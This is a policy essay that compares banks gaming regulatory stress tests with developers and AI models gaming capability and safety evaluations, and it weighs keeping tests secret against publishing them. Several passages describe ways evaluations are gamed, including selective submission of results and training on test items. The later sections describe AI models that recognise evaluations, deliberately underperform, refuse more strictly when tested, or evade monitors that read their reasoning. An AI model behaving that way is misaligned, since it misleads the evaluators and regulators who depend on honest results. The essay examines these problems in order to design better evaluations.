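A bank can also shed risk just before the supervisor records its balance sheet and take it back afterwards. Banks do this around ordinary reporting dates. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* reports that they shrink their repo positions (short-term loans secured by securities) by about 12.5% before the end of a quarter and up to 25% before the end of a year. They start about a week before the year-end and take more than ten days to return to normal.

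In *Gaming the Test?* (2025), Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj looked for behaviour beyond this routine before the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023. Using confidential supervisory data, they compared the tested banks (79 in 2021 and 95 in 2023) with untested banks of similar business model and risk. In the quarter before the test, the average tested bank raised its capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points. The 25% of banks that later lost the most capital in the test had raised their ratios by 2 points, while the 25% that lost the least had made no significant change. A 2-point increase would offset more than half of the fall in the invented bank's capital ratio in the scenario.

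Banks raised their capital ratios mainly by cutting risk-weighted assets, and the effect faded while the test was under way. Over the same period, their liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash-like assets with a month of heavy withdrawals, fell by 30%. So they looked stronger on capital partly by becoming more exposed to a run, which is how Dexia and Banco Popular failed. Weak banks also had a good idea that they were weak, since 40–50% of the weakest quarter of banks in one round were in the weakest quarter again in the next, compared with 25% if the ranking were random.

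The comparison has the same weakness as the one by Kok and colleagues. Even after matching, the typical tested bank was about 18 times the size of its untested counterpart. Barbieri and colleagues adjust for differences between the groups, but some of the 2 points may come from things that only big banks do.

Banks can also help each other. *In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything* describes a May 2018 memo about a proposal for an American bank to swap assets temporarily with a European one. Staff at the European bank noted a "mutual benefit", because the American and European tests fall at different times of year. The memo is thin evidence, since it reached the trade publication Risk.net as a screenshot from an anonymous whistleblower. But several current and former bankers and regulators acknowledged that some window dressing had always gone on.

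The Federal Reserve responded by picking the day for its market shock from a window of several months and telling the banks only afterwards. When it concluded that banks were still gaming the window, it lengthened it by moving the start from 1 January to the previous 1 October. A bank that wants to look safe on the day must now look safe for much longer, which costs more.

### Assets that the test underprices

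A bank can also exploit the test by making riskier loans that the Federal Reserve's models can't distinguish from safer ones. For example, two companies may have the same credit rating and be in the same industry, but one pays two percentage points more interest because its local bankers know it's about to lose its main customer. The test requires the same capital for both loans, so the worse loan earns the bank a higher return on that capital. A manager who is paid to maximise the return on capital will drift towards such loans even without intending to cheat. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects more of this as the Federal Reserve discloses its models.

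How far a bank can manage to the test depends on how well it can predict the test. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) investigated this in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, a paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for two scenarios, one adverse and one severely adverse. Each set 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two scenarios could easily have hurt different types of loan. For each of 30 banks, Glasserman and Tangirala plotted the loss rates in one scenario against those in the other, with a point for each type of loan. The points lay almost on a straight line, with an average R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. In effect, the severe scenario scaled up the losses from the adverse one. At Bank of America, for example, losses on every type of loan were about 25% higher in the severe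 scenario.

Results were also stable over time. Projected losses for each bank and type of loan in 2013 had a correlation of 0.99 with those in 2014. The correlation is so high partly because losses are measured in dollars, and a bank with a large credit-card business will have large card losses every year. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, had a correlation of 0.74, or 0.90 without one outlier, a small Goldman Sachs portfolio. Investors seem to have learned little from the 2014 results. Banks' share prices the next day showed no significant relation to their reported losses, though the Federal Reserve had announced other news about the banks at the same time.

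When results are predictable, a bank can work out most of its score in advance and see which changes would improve it. Predictability is not evidence of gaming, because a bank that changes little should get similar results from a test that changes little. Glasserman and Tangirala worry, though, that banks will create new risks that are harder to detect. They suggest using more scenarios and varying them in kind as well as in severity. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, the Federal Reserve has instead used only the severely adverse scenario since 2020 in the test that sets capital, so nobody can now repeat the comparison.

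### Relying on one model

If the supervisor's model decides how much capital a bank must hold, the bank gains little from building a better model of its own. It may do better to hire people who can reproduce the supervisor's answers. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that this could lead to a "model monoculture". In 2011 William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed, had compared such a supervisor to a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never finds out whether the child can do the work alone.

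*DFAST monoculture is its own test* points out that American rules now require less independent work from banks than they used to. Originally, every bank with more than $10 billion of assets had to run its own test. Now only the eight most systemically important banks must do so every year, and most banks with less than $250 billion are exempt.

The evidence that banks copy the Federal Reserve is mixed. Gutierrez Gallardo, in *Stress testing convergence*, describes banks starting to manage their capital to the Federal Reserve's projections. But *US banks lowball loan pain, overstate trading hit in Fed tests* reports that the eight biggest banks' own estimates of loan-loss provisions were 18% below the Federal Reserve's in one round. Banks copying the Federal Reserve would have come closer. However, the gap is in the banks' favour, so it might come from optimism as easily as from independent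 thought.

Stronger evidence of a monoculture comes from what banks own. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that the portfolios of the largest American banks had grown more alike since 2012, as the banks cut back on loans that lose the most in the test. Gandhi and Purnanandam (2023), in *United They Fall*, found that tested banks' exposures to risk had converged, while those of untested banks and other companies had not. Cutting back on dangerous loans is partly what the supervisor wanted, but every bank used the same definition of dangerous. If the Federal Reserve's model is wrong about one kind of loan, they may all hold too much of it. Rhee and Dogra (2024), in *Stress tests and model monoculture*, show in theory that even a sound bank has a reason to hold whatever the regulator considers safe if the test might misclassify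 the bank as risky.

In Europe, Barbieri and colleagues found the opposite. Tested banks' portfolios became about 1% less similar to those of other banks before the test and about 2% less similar during and after it. A likely reason is that European banks use their own models and so have no common model to converge on. This suggests a trade-off in choosing who runs the test. The European design let banks adjust their models in their own favour, as Niepmann and Stebunovs found. The American design mostly prevents this but pushes banks towards the same assets. The Systemic Risk Centre recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models and run their tests at the same time, which would limit both problems but require doing the work twice.

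### How much banks have gamed the tests

One can reasonably argue that all this has had only a marginal effect. Capital ratios at large American banks have more than doubled since the crisis. Supervisors noticed the macro hedges and dealt with them. Big banks have still failed the tests, including Citigroup in 2014, because of weak internal processes and not its projected losses. Some of the known gaming is also fairly mild, since it only shifts payouts to shareholders by a few months. Cornett and colleagues (2020), cited by Barbieri and colleagues, found that tested American banks paid out less just before a test and more than untested banks at other times.

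This is probably right about the banking system as a whole, but it is less convincing about individual weak banks, which stress tests are meant to find. An average rise of 0.2 points before a European test hardly matters, but a rise of 2 points among the weakest banks does. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers can detect window dressing from balance sheets but can't easily see when a loan officer chooses the worse of two loans that look the same.

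Banks can game a stress test only so far because their capital is real, whereas nothing comparable backs an AI model's score. The invented bank can move risky assets to a cooperative European bank for a month, but it will still have its $60 billion of shareholders' money when the test is over.

### Choosing which model to submit

The best-documented case of gaming an AI evaluation took place on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in private before releasing its Llama 4 models.

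Picking the best of many results raises the score even if the models are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions they submitted scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level.

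Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute, and anyone with access to the site could repeat it.

Luck also distorts rankings even when nobody has hidden anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 models had published scores. The two joint leaders had solved 79.2% of the tasks. Models at the top of a ranking tend to be lucky as well as good, so their scores tend to be too high. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

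Outsiders don't know how many versions of a model a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many it could have tried while still having a lead too large to put down to chance. The number depends on how alike the versions are, because similar versions make the same mistakes, so choosing the best of them benefits less from luck. In their illustrations, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. They also compare 394 pairs of adjacent models on another public ranking. In 391 pairs, the gap is too small to rule out chance, even with no hidden versions. Neighbours on a list of almost 400 models are bound to be close, but the result is still a reason not to read much into a difference of one place.

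Developers want high scores in these rankings but low scores in a government test for dangerous capabilities, where they can use the same method to select the lowest score. Suppose the limit is 40% on 100 hacking tasks and the model's true success rate is 42%. In a single test, the model has about a 31% chance of scoring below the limit. If the developer can test five equally capable versions and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about 84%, or somewhat less if the versions tend to fail the same tasks. A bank can't do this because it has only one balance sheet to submit.

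### Training on the test

A developer can also train a model on the test's own questions, or on very similar ones. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on similar questions. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the total. The extra Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks, so the model's general ability hardly changed.

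Developers don't have equal access to this material. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Private testing widens the gap because every version a developer enters collects more of the visitors' requests.

An AI developer can do the same with a safety test by training a model to refuse the kinds of request that the evaluator uses. The model then does well on the test but may still answer a user who phrases the same request differently. This resembles the macro hedge, which paid out in the recession that the Federal Reserve specified and perhaps in no other. If every developer trains against the same few public tests, their models may also end up with the same weaknesses, as American banks' loan portfolios may have.

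### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Moonshot gave up some ability, so this is not gaming in the sense of the Arena experiment. A model that has never seen a technique is likely to be worse at it in real life as well as in a test, but the risk may not have fallen by as much as the score.

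One reason for doubt is that attackers can try again. If the model's failures are random, someone who tries each task twice will succeed at 96% of them, more than the unfiltered model would in one try. If the model always fails at the same tasks, trying again won't help, and the removal has achieved more. The overall score can't distinguish these cases, but running each task 20 times would.

Attackers can also put the missing knowledge back. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. Much of what is known about attacking computers is on the public internet, and an attacker could collect it for retraining or let the model look it up during an attack. An evaluator could measure how long the protection lasts by giving a small team a fixed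 budget to retrain the model and seeing how soon the score returns to 90%. The removal would be a real safeguard if this took months and a large computing bill, but it would stop only casual users if it took an afternoon.

The fall was also small compared with the rise from the previous model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot's choice probably made the model somewhat less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, especially when used by unskilled people.

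### When the model recognises the test

Every trick that banks have used needed people to carry it out. Somebody had to buy a hedge or propose an asset swap, for example, and a supervisor can question those people and read their memos.

An AI model that recognises a test can make itself look safer even if its developer does nothing to influence the result. It can underperform, or refuse harmful requests more strictly than it would with a customer. The developer may then be as misled as the government.

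Developers have started to measure evaluation awareness and report it in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because evaluators usually look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning. A count of these written signs misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down, so it is best read as a minimum.

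A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. A model might remark that a task looks artificial and then behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Evaluators can check by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal a test, such as invented company names or a server that holds only the target file. A model that can't tell tests from ordinary work has no basis for behaving differently during tests, much as a bank that doesn't know which date the Federal Reserve will use has to look safe every day. But the Federal Reserve only needs to keep a date secret, whereas an AI evaluator has to imitate real work convincingly, which gets harder as models improve.

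### Telling a better score from a safer model

A real improvement should outlast the test. Much of the rise in European banks' capital ratios disappeared within months, which a second measurement on an unannounced date would have revealed. Some weeks after release, an AI evaluator can test the product customers are using, and should confirm that it has the same model and safeguards as the version tested earlier. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one available to the public.

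The improvement should also carry over to new tasks that require the same ability. If a model refuses the evaluator's 200 requests about nerve agents but answers new ones written by a chemist, it has learned only to pass the test. Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) showed that small edits can be chosen to hurt one model more than others and so change the ranking. The evaluator should therefore settle the new wording before seeing how any model responds to it.

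A score means little unless evaluators know how many attempts the developer made. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models before it closed in 2025, permanently published the results of every model that developers submitted, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A government that can't publish results about weapons could still keep a private register of every version tested, including those the developer abandoned.

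A firm's results can improve partly because the test has changed. Goldman Sachs's projected trading losses fell from $18 billion in the 2024 stress test to $300 million in the 2025 test. The DESK's *US banks boosted trading assets ahead of new lenient stress test results* (2025) attributes the drop partly to tighter risk controls at the bank and partly to an easier test, which no longer applied the market shock to private equity investments. Measuring how much each contributed would require rerunning the new portfolio under the old method.

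An evaluator can also ask what a firm spent or gave up to improve its result. Raising $3 billion of new capital is expensive for a bank's shareholders, while a $50 million hedge that has the same effect on the test is suspiciously cheap. A developer that has made its model safer can usually say what it changed and what it gave up, as Moonshot could. If a model's score on a dangerous capability drops by half and the developer can't explain why, the evaluator should check whether the test is faulty or the model is performing below its ability.

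Finally, the result should still hold after evaluators remove clues that the model is being tested. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in an obvious test and 80% in a disguised one, the evaluator should report 80%. The refusal rate in real use may be lower still, since the model may have recognised some of the disguised requests as tests too.

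## Keeping the test secret or publishing it in advance

Most of the tricks banks use depend on knowing roughly what the test will contain, so supervisors have a reason to keep it secret. The Federal Reserve kept a large part of its test secret for years. In September 2026, after the banks had sued, it committed to publishing nearly all of the test and asking for comments every year. That summer, the White House finished a framework for testing AI models and declined to publish the framework.

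A tester can keep four things secret. The scenario is the imagined crisis or, for an AI model, the feared outcome and the kind of attacker. The scoring model turns what happens in the test into a result. The pass mark is the capital minimum for a bank or the capability threshold for an AI model. The items are the individual questions and tasks. A bank stress test has no separate items because every bank gets the same single question, the scenario. An AI evaluation may have hundreds of items, and these are the part a developer can train a model on.

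A bank that sees the scenario before the supervisor records its balance sheet can rearrange its assets, but once the balance sheet is recorded, it can do little about that year's result. Similarly, an evaluator could show a developer every question without harm once the developer had handed over a fixed version of the model.

### The older American practice

The Federal Reserve used to publish the scenario before each test, and the capital minimum was also public, but the Fed kept most of the scoring model secret. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), in which the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams summarize their own research, explains that banks got only a broad description of the models until 2018. Under the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019), banks also got some equations and key variables and could see how the models treated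 hypothetical loan portfolios, but they still could not calculate their own results.

Tarullo, who was still in charge of supervision, defended this in a 2016 speech. He argued that full disclosure would let banks take the risks that the models measured badly. Several academics agreed. Guynn observed in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing* that Feldberg, Metrick and Flannery all seemed to oppose any further disclosure of models or scenarios.

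The banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly, at great cost.

### What secrecy costs

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) offers some support for both secrecy and publication. In its model, a bank chooses between a safe portfolio, which always passes, and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky portfolio would do in a crisis. The regulator has only a rough estimate, and passes the bank if that estimate is above a set threshold. A bank that fails must switch to the safe portfolio and bears a cost for having failed. The bank always prefers the risky portfolio, but that portfolio is better for society only if it would do reasonably well in a crisis.

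Suppose the risky portfolio is equally likely to be one of three loan books. The numbers are invented.

| Loan book | Profit for the bank, $ million | Value to society, $ million | Chance that the regulator's model passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 | −20 | 20% |
| Sound | 20 | 10 | 60% |
| Excellent | 40 | 30 | 90% |

If the regulator publishes its model, the bank can check in advance whether a portfolio will pass. It will then game the test by buying any portfolio that passes, including a poor one. Society gains $9.7 million on average, after the poor portfolios that pass cancel part of the benefit from the others.

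If the model is secret, the bank must weigh the profit from passing against the cost of failing. When failing costs $20 million, the bank avoids the poor book and buys the other two, and society's average gain rises to $11 million. When failing costs $50 million, the bank also gives up the sound book, because its expected profit from that book (60% of $20 million, or $12 million) is less than its expected loss from failing (40% of $50 million, or $20 million). Society's average gain then falls to $9 million, less than if the regulator had published the model.

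The regulator could make the secret test easier. If a lower mark raised the chances of passing to 30%, 80% and 95%, the bank that fears a $50 million cost would buy the sound book again, and society would gain $12.2 million. But the same mark applies to every bank. A bank that loses only $3 million by failing would have avoided the poor book under the stricter mark but buys it under the easier one. Leitner and Williams show that if banks differ enough from each other, publishing the model can be better.

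A regulator can also publish part of the model. For example, it could promise to tell a bank whenever the model rates an asset very highly. A bank that hears nothing will infer that the rating is lower and may avoid the asset. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best even when the regulator can set the pass mark freely, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk. But they warn that the hypothetical portfolios in the 2019 disclosure could attract too many banks into the same investments, because banks can be certain how the test will treat them.

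In this example, publishing the test does harm only because the model sometimes passes a poor book, and keeping it secret does harm only because the model sometimes fails a sound one. The less accurate a test is, the more harm either choice can do, and AI evaluations are not very accurate.

How well the theory applies to AI depends on what the developer knows. The bank in the theory knows exactly how good its loans are, so fear of a hidden test makes it avoid the bad ones. A developer may not know whether its AI model can help with a pathogen, and fear can't make it avoid a danger it hasn't noticed. The theory fits refusals better, because everyone agrees that a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. A developer that can't see the test questions has to train its model to refuse all such requests. But if failing would mean losing months of sales, the developer might also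 make the model refuse ordinary questions from vaccine researchers, much as the bank turns down sound loans for fear of the test.

There is a little evidence that banks behave like this. Leitner and Williams cite a study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino which suggests that uncertainty about new mortgage rules led banks to lend less. But that study concerned rules that regulators had not yet settled, rather than a secret test.

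### From the lawsuit to the final rules

In 2016, years before anyone sued over the secrecy of the stress tests, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation claimed that the Federal Reserve's annual review broke the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules for public comment. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* replied that the transparency the committee wanted would make the tests much less effective and another crisis more likely.

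From 2020, the test determined each bank's stress capital buffer, so a modelling choice could cost a bank billions of dollars. Banks could ask for a correction, but according to The Spokesman-Review, the Federal Reserve didn't grant one until August 2024, when it lowered Goldman Sachs's buffer.

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would change its stress test. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (December 2024)* (2024) suggests that the Federal Reserve seemed to acknowledge some of the legal concerns in the lawsuit when it announced the changes, but Gibson Dunn represented the plaintiffs.

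The groups wanted the scenarios and models to go through notice and comment. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) points out that they did not ask the court to abolish the tests. In the complaint, as quoted by Banking Dive, they called the models "adopted in secret" and blamed them for unexplained swings in capital requirements. They argued that banks had to hold extra capital to guard against those swings, which left less for loans to small businesses. Leitner and Williams's theory describes the same caution, though the groups had an obvious interest in lower requirements.

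American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit* reports that the banks wanted a decision by 31 October 2025, in time for the next test. In May, however, both sides asked the judge to pause the case. Law360's *Bank Policy Institute et al v. Board of Governors* reports that they told the court the Federal Reserve was already addressing the groups' concerns. On 1 October they asked for a longer pause.

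On 24 October, the Federal Reserve issued two proposals, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarised. The first asked for comments on the models and on a procedure for consulting the public every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The second asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios. The board voted 6–1 to go ahead. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* notes that the models had never been published before. The documentation covered equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. The board also proposed guides for more of the scenario's variables, which would leave its staff less freedom to surprise the banks.

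The Federal Reserve first used the new procedure that winter. It received comments on the 2026 scenarios, published its replies, and changed both the hypothetical recession and the market shock, partly because of the comments and partly because of newer data, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. It also left every bank's capital buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments.

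On 30 September 2026 the board adopted the final rules, again by 6 to 1. The financial journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that they differ little from the proposals. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Federal Reserve will use whichever causes the larger loss. The two-year averaging will start in 2028, so that every model in the average will have been through public comment. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions came from comments on the earlier drafts.

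### The case for disclosure

The banks understandably argue that keeping the formulas secret is unfair. If a formula makes the invented bank hold another $5 billion, its owners need to see the formula to tell whether the increase reflects a real risk or a mistake, and what the bank could do to reduce it.

Outsiders can also make the test more accurate. Covas, an outsider, noticed that the models projected higher running costs for a bank whenever its deposits at the central bank grew. If the equations were published, other people could find such mistakes sooner.

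The legal argument is that a number that binds a private company is in effect a rule, so an agency should have to explain it in public and answer objections. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, agrees with much of this. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Bowman as disappointed that the board had dealt with long-standing problems "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Bowman also argues that the changes will reassure the public that a bank's projected losses and capital requirement reflect its risks.

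### Barr's objections

Barr cast the only vote against the 2025 proposals and the only vote against the final rules. In his October 2025 statement, he expects more gaming. He also expects banks to hold less capital above the minimum, because test results will be more predictable, and to put less effort into managing their own risks.

Barr also thinks the models will fall behind. Banks keep inventing products, and under the new procedure the Federal Reserve can make a significant change only after public comment. OFHEO, which had to publish every parameter, never updated its model of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When the board froze the buffers in February 2026, Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called the freeze an example of the stagnation that the comment process causes. The freeze does fit his argument, but it happened while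 the agency was introducing a new procedure, so it is weak evidence that every later update will be slow.

Another worry is that the test will get easier if the Federal Reserve accepts some of the banks' objections each year, even if every objection is correct, because banks will object when a model overestimates their losses and keep quiet when it underestimates them. Suppose a model has ten errors of equal size, five that overestimate losses and five that underestimate them, so its estimate of total losses is about right. If banks get three of the overestimates corrected and nobody reports the underestimates, the total becomes too low, although the model now contains fewer errors.

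The ratchet is plausible because banks have far more money at stake than anyone else who might comment, but it isn't inevitable. For example, the second market shock can only raise a bank's projected trading losses. Academics and groups such as Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, can also report errors that make the test too lenient now that the models are public, though they have fewer people than banks do to look for them.

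While disclosing its models, the board also proposed changes to them. According to Barr, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about 100 basis points (one percentage point) higher if the new models for credit, market and operational risk had been used in the 2024 or 2025 test. That is roughly $115 billion of capital across the tested banks. He objects, for instance, that the new mortgage model ignores regional differences in losses and that losses from fraud and legal failures no longer depend on how bad the recession is.

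This isn't an estimate of the effect of disclosure, because the Federal Reserve could have made the same changes in secret. It is also only part of the total. The board expected its new model of banks' income to offset most of the difference, and said the final rules would not materially change overall capital requirements. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic. The size of the effect from gaming is unknown, and Barr points out that the board acknowledged gaming would increase but did not try to measure it.

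The hardest objection to answer is that the board cannot undo the disclosure. If the comments had shown that publishing the models was a mistake, the banks would still have had them, and secrecy would return only when the models had changed a great deal. Barr thinks the board should have asked whether to publish before it published. An agency that starts with secrecy can disclose more later.

### Why binding tests are hard to keep secret

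The Federal Reserve proposed these changes without a court order. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* quotes a statement that the board made its commitments "in an effort to avoid litigation". It also acted partly because a majority of the board wanted the changes anyway. But the legal threat worked because the test set a requirement. If supervisors had used the results only to decide where to look, the banks would have had less to gain from a lawsuit and a weaker claim that the models were rules.

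In a September 2025 speech, Barr suggested separating the capital buffer from the stress test, according to Orrick's *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing* (2025). Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a former Federal Reserve official, similarly wants supervisors to stop setting capital with the test and use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. If the test no longer set capital, it could stay unpredictable. The Bank Policy Institute replied that Barr's approach was neither good policy nor consistent with the law, according to Banking Dive.

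A government that makes an AI evaluation binding should expect the same pressure. If a failed evaluation could block a release worth billions of dollars, the developer would want to see the questions, the grading and the reasons for the threshold, and would have good lawyers to help it get them. American law exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from notice and comment, so a test run by the NSA might avoid some of this pressure, though one run by the Department of Commerce probably would not. Legislators would therefore do better to settle in the original law which parts of the test stay secret, and for how long, than to leave the question to a later lawsuit.

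### Public, held-out and classified AI tests

Anyone can repeat a public benchmark and find bad questions in it, but they can also train a model on it. Singh and colleagues found that this training can raise the model's score without much change in its general ability.

NIST's new platform, AI Technology Evaluation, keeps its test items secret and publishes almost everything else. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations can submit a task with a dataset that nobody else has seen. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them and publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty. The platform started in July with a single example model and three tests, none of which measures a dangerous capability. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists a test plan, the number of trials and the scoring formula for each test. The test on curating human genome data, for example, has 10,000 trials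 and reports an average error rate.

NIST's *FAQs* rightly warn that a score on these few tasks may not carry over to new data. The platform is voluntary and has no pass mark, so developers have little reason to challenge it in court.

Test questions are hard to keep secret. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, every question arrives in readable form and can end up in the logs, so the test is secret only until its first use. To prevent this, the evaluator needs either its own copy of the model or a promise from the developer not to read or keep the questions, and somebody has to check that the developer keeps that promise. The people who write the questions also know them, and may later work with a developer.

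The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 hides far more, including the threshold. There are good reasons to classify some of it. A realistic hacking task may rely on a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and the choice of tasks may reveal what the NSA can do or what it fears. These reasons apply mainly to the tasks themselves, less to the number of attempts a model gets, and hardly at all to the procedure for appealing a verdict.

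| Test | Scenario or type of task | Scoring | Pass mark | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 2019 to 2024 | Public before the test | Partly described | Public | None |
| Federal Reserve under the 2026 rules | Open to comment, then public | Public | Public | None |
| Public AI benchmark | Public | Public | Usually none | Public |
| NIST's platform | Public | Public | None | Secret |
| Benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities; details classified | Classified | Classified | Classified |

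The voluntary framework that accompanies the benchmark is a separate document, and the order printed in the Federal Register does not make it secret. The White House finished the framework at the start of August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. The framework leaves out models with downloadable weights.

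This is close to the worst arrangement for a test. The firms under test know the rules and everyone else has to guess, so secrecy doesn't serve its usual purpose of stopping those firms from gaming the test. A smaller developer that wasn't invited can't prepare, and an outside expert can't point out mistakes. The vague terms also cause the problem that Leitner and Williams describe, because a developer that can't tell what counts as a national security risk may hold back something useful.

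The framework is voluntary, so developers have no binding requirement to challenge as the banks did. The pressure to publish has come from outside the industry. In August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, list of participants and legal authority under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, and its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for publication.

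The government soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Such a suit can only produce documents that already exist. The banks, by contrast, got the right to comment every year, and the agency has to respond.

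### Publishing the rules and hiding the questions

A government could publish the methods and thresholds, keep the test items secret, replace some of them regularly, and release the old ones. It would announce, for example, that a cyber test has 100 tasks of a described kind, that a model gets 20 attempts at each, and that the limit is 40%. The developer would not see a task until the evaluator retired it, when anyone could examine it.

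This answers most of the banks' complaints. A developer would know the standard and could practise on retired tasks, so an honest developer would be less likely to fail unexpectedly. Outsiders could criticise the method at once and the tasks after a delay. If they found that 10 of 100 retired tasks had been impossible because of a broken server, the evaluator could correct the old scores.

Retired tasks also help to detect training on the test. Suppose a new model completes 60% of 200 retired tasks and 40% of 200 fresh ones, while an older model, built before either set existed, does equally well on both. This 20-point gap is about four times what chance would typically produce with that many tasks, so the new model has probably learned the released ones. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the suspicious pattern may be the reverse, where a model fails the familiar tasks but completes new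 ones.

The evaluator can also use the older model to check whether the test's difficulty has changed. If that model completes 50% of the old tasks and 42% of their replacements, the test has become harder, and the evaluator should adjust for this before comparing models. Otherwise a model could fall below the limit just because the new tasks are harder.

A public threshold gives developers a reason to aim just below it, and Barr expects banks to trim their spare capital for a similar reason. To counter this, the evaluator could require the whole margin of error to be below the limit. If the limit were 40%, a model would have to score about 30% or less on a test of 100 tasks, or about 35% or less on a test of 400. Developers would then have an incentive to ask for more testing, when they usually have an incentive to ask for less.

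The plan works less well for the most dangerous tasks. A retired hacking task is harmless once the software company has fixed the flaw, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous. The evaluator could show the most dangerous tasks to a few cleared experts who don't work for it or for any developer, and publish their opinion.

Future models also learn from released tasks what a test looks like. A model trained on hundreds of the government's practice servers may recognise the next one, even if the task on it is new. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, which are obviously tests anyway, but it could make the results of agent tasks unreliable. The evaluator should therefore release only a sample of the agent tasks, perhaps letting researchers use the rest under an agreement not to share them.

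Some tests have no stock of questions to rotate. An uplift trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes eight weeks, and a government can't run a new one for every model. Red-teamers invent their attacks as they go. In both cases, the evaluator can publish the design and the pass mark in advance and keep the procedural details or the testers' identities secret.

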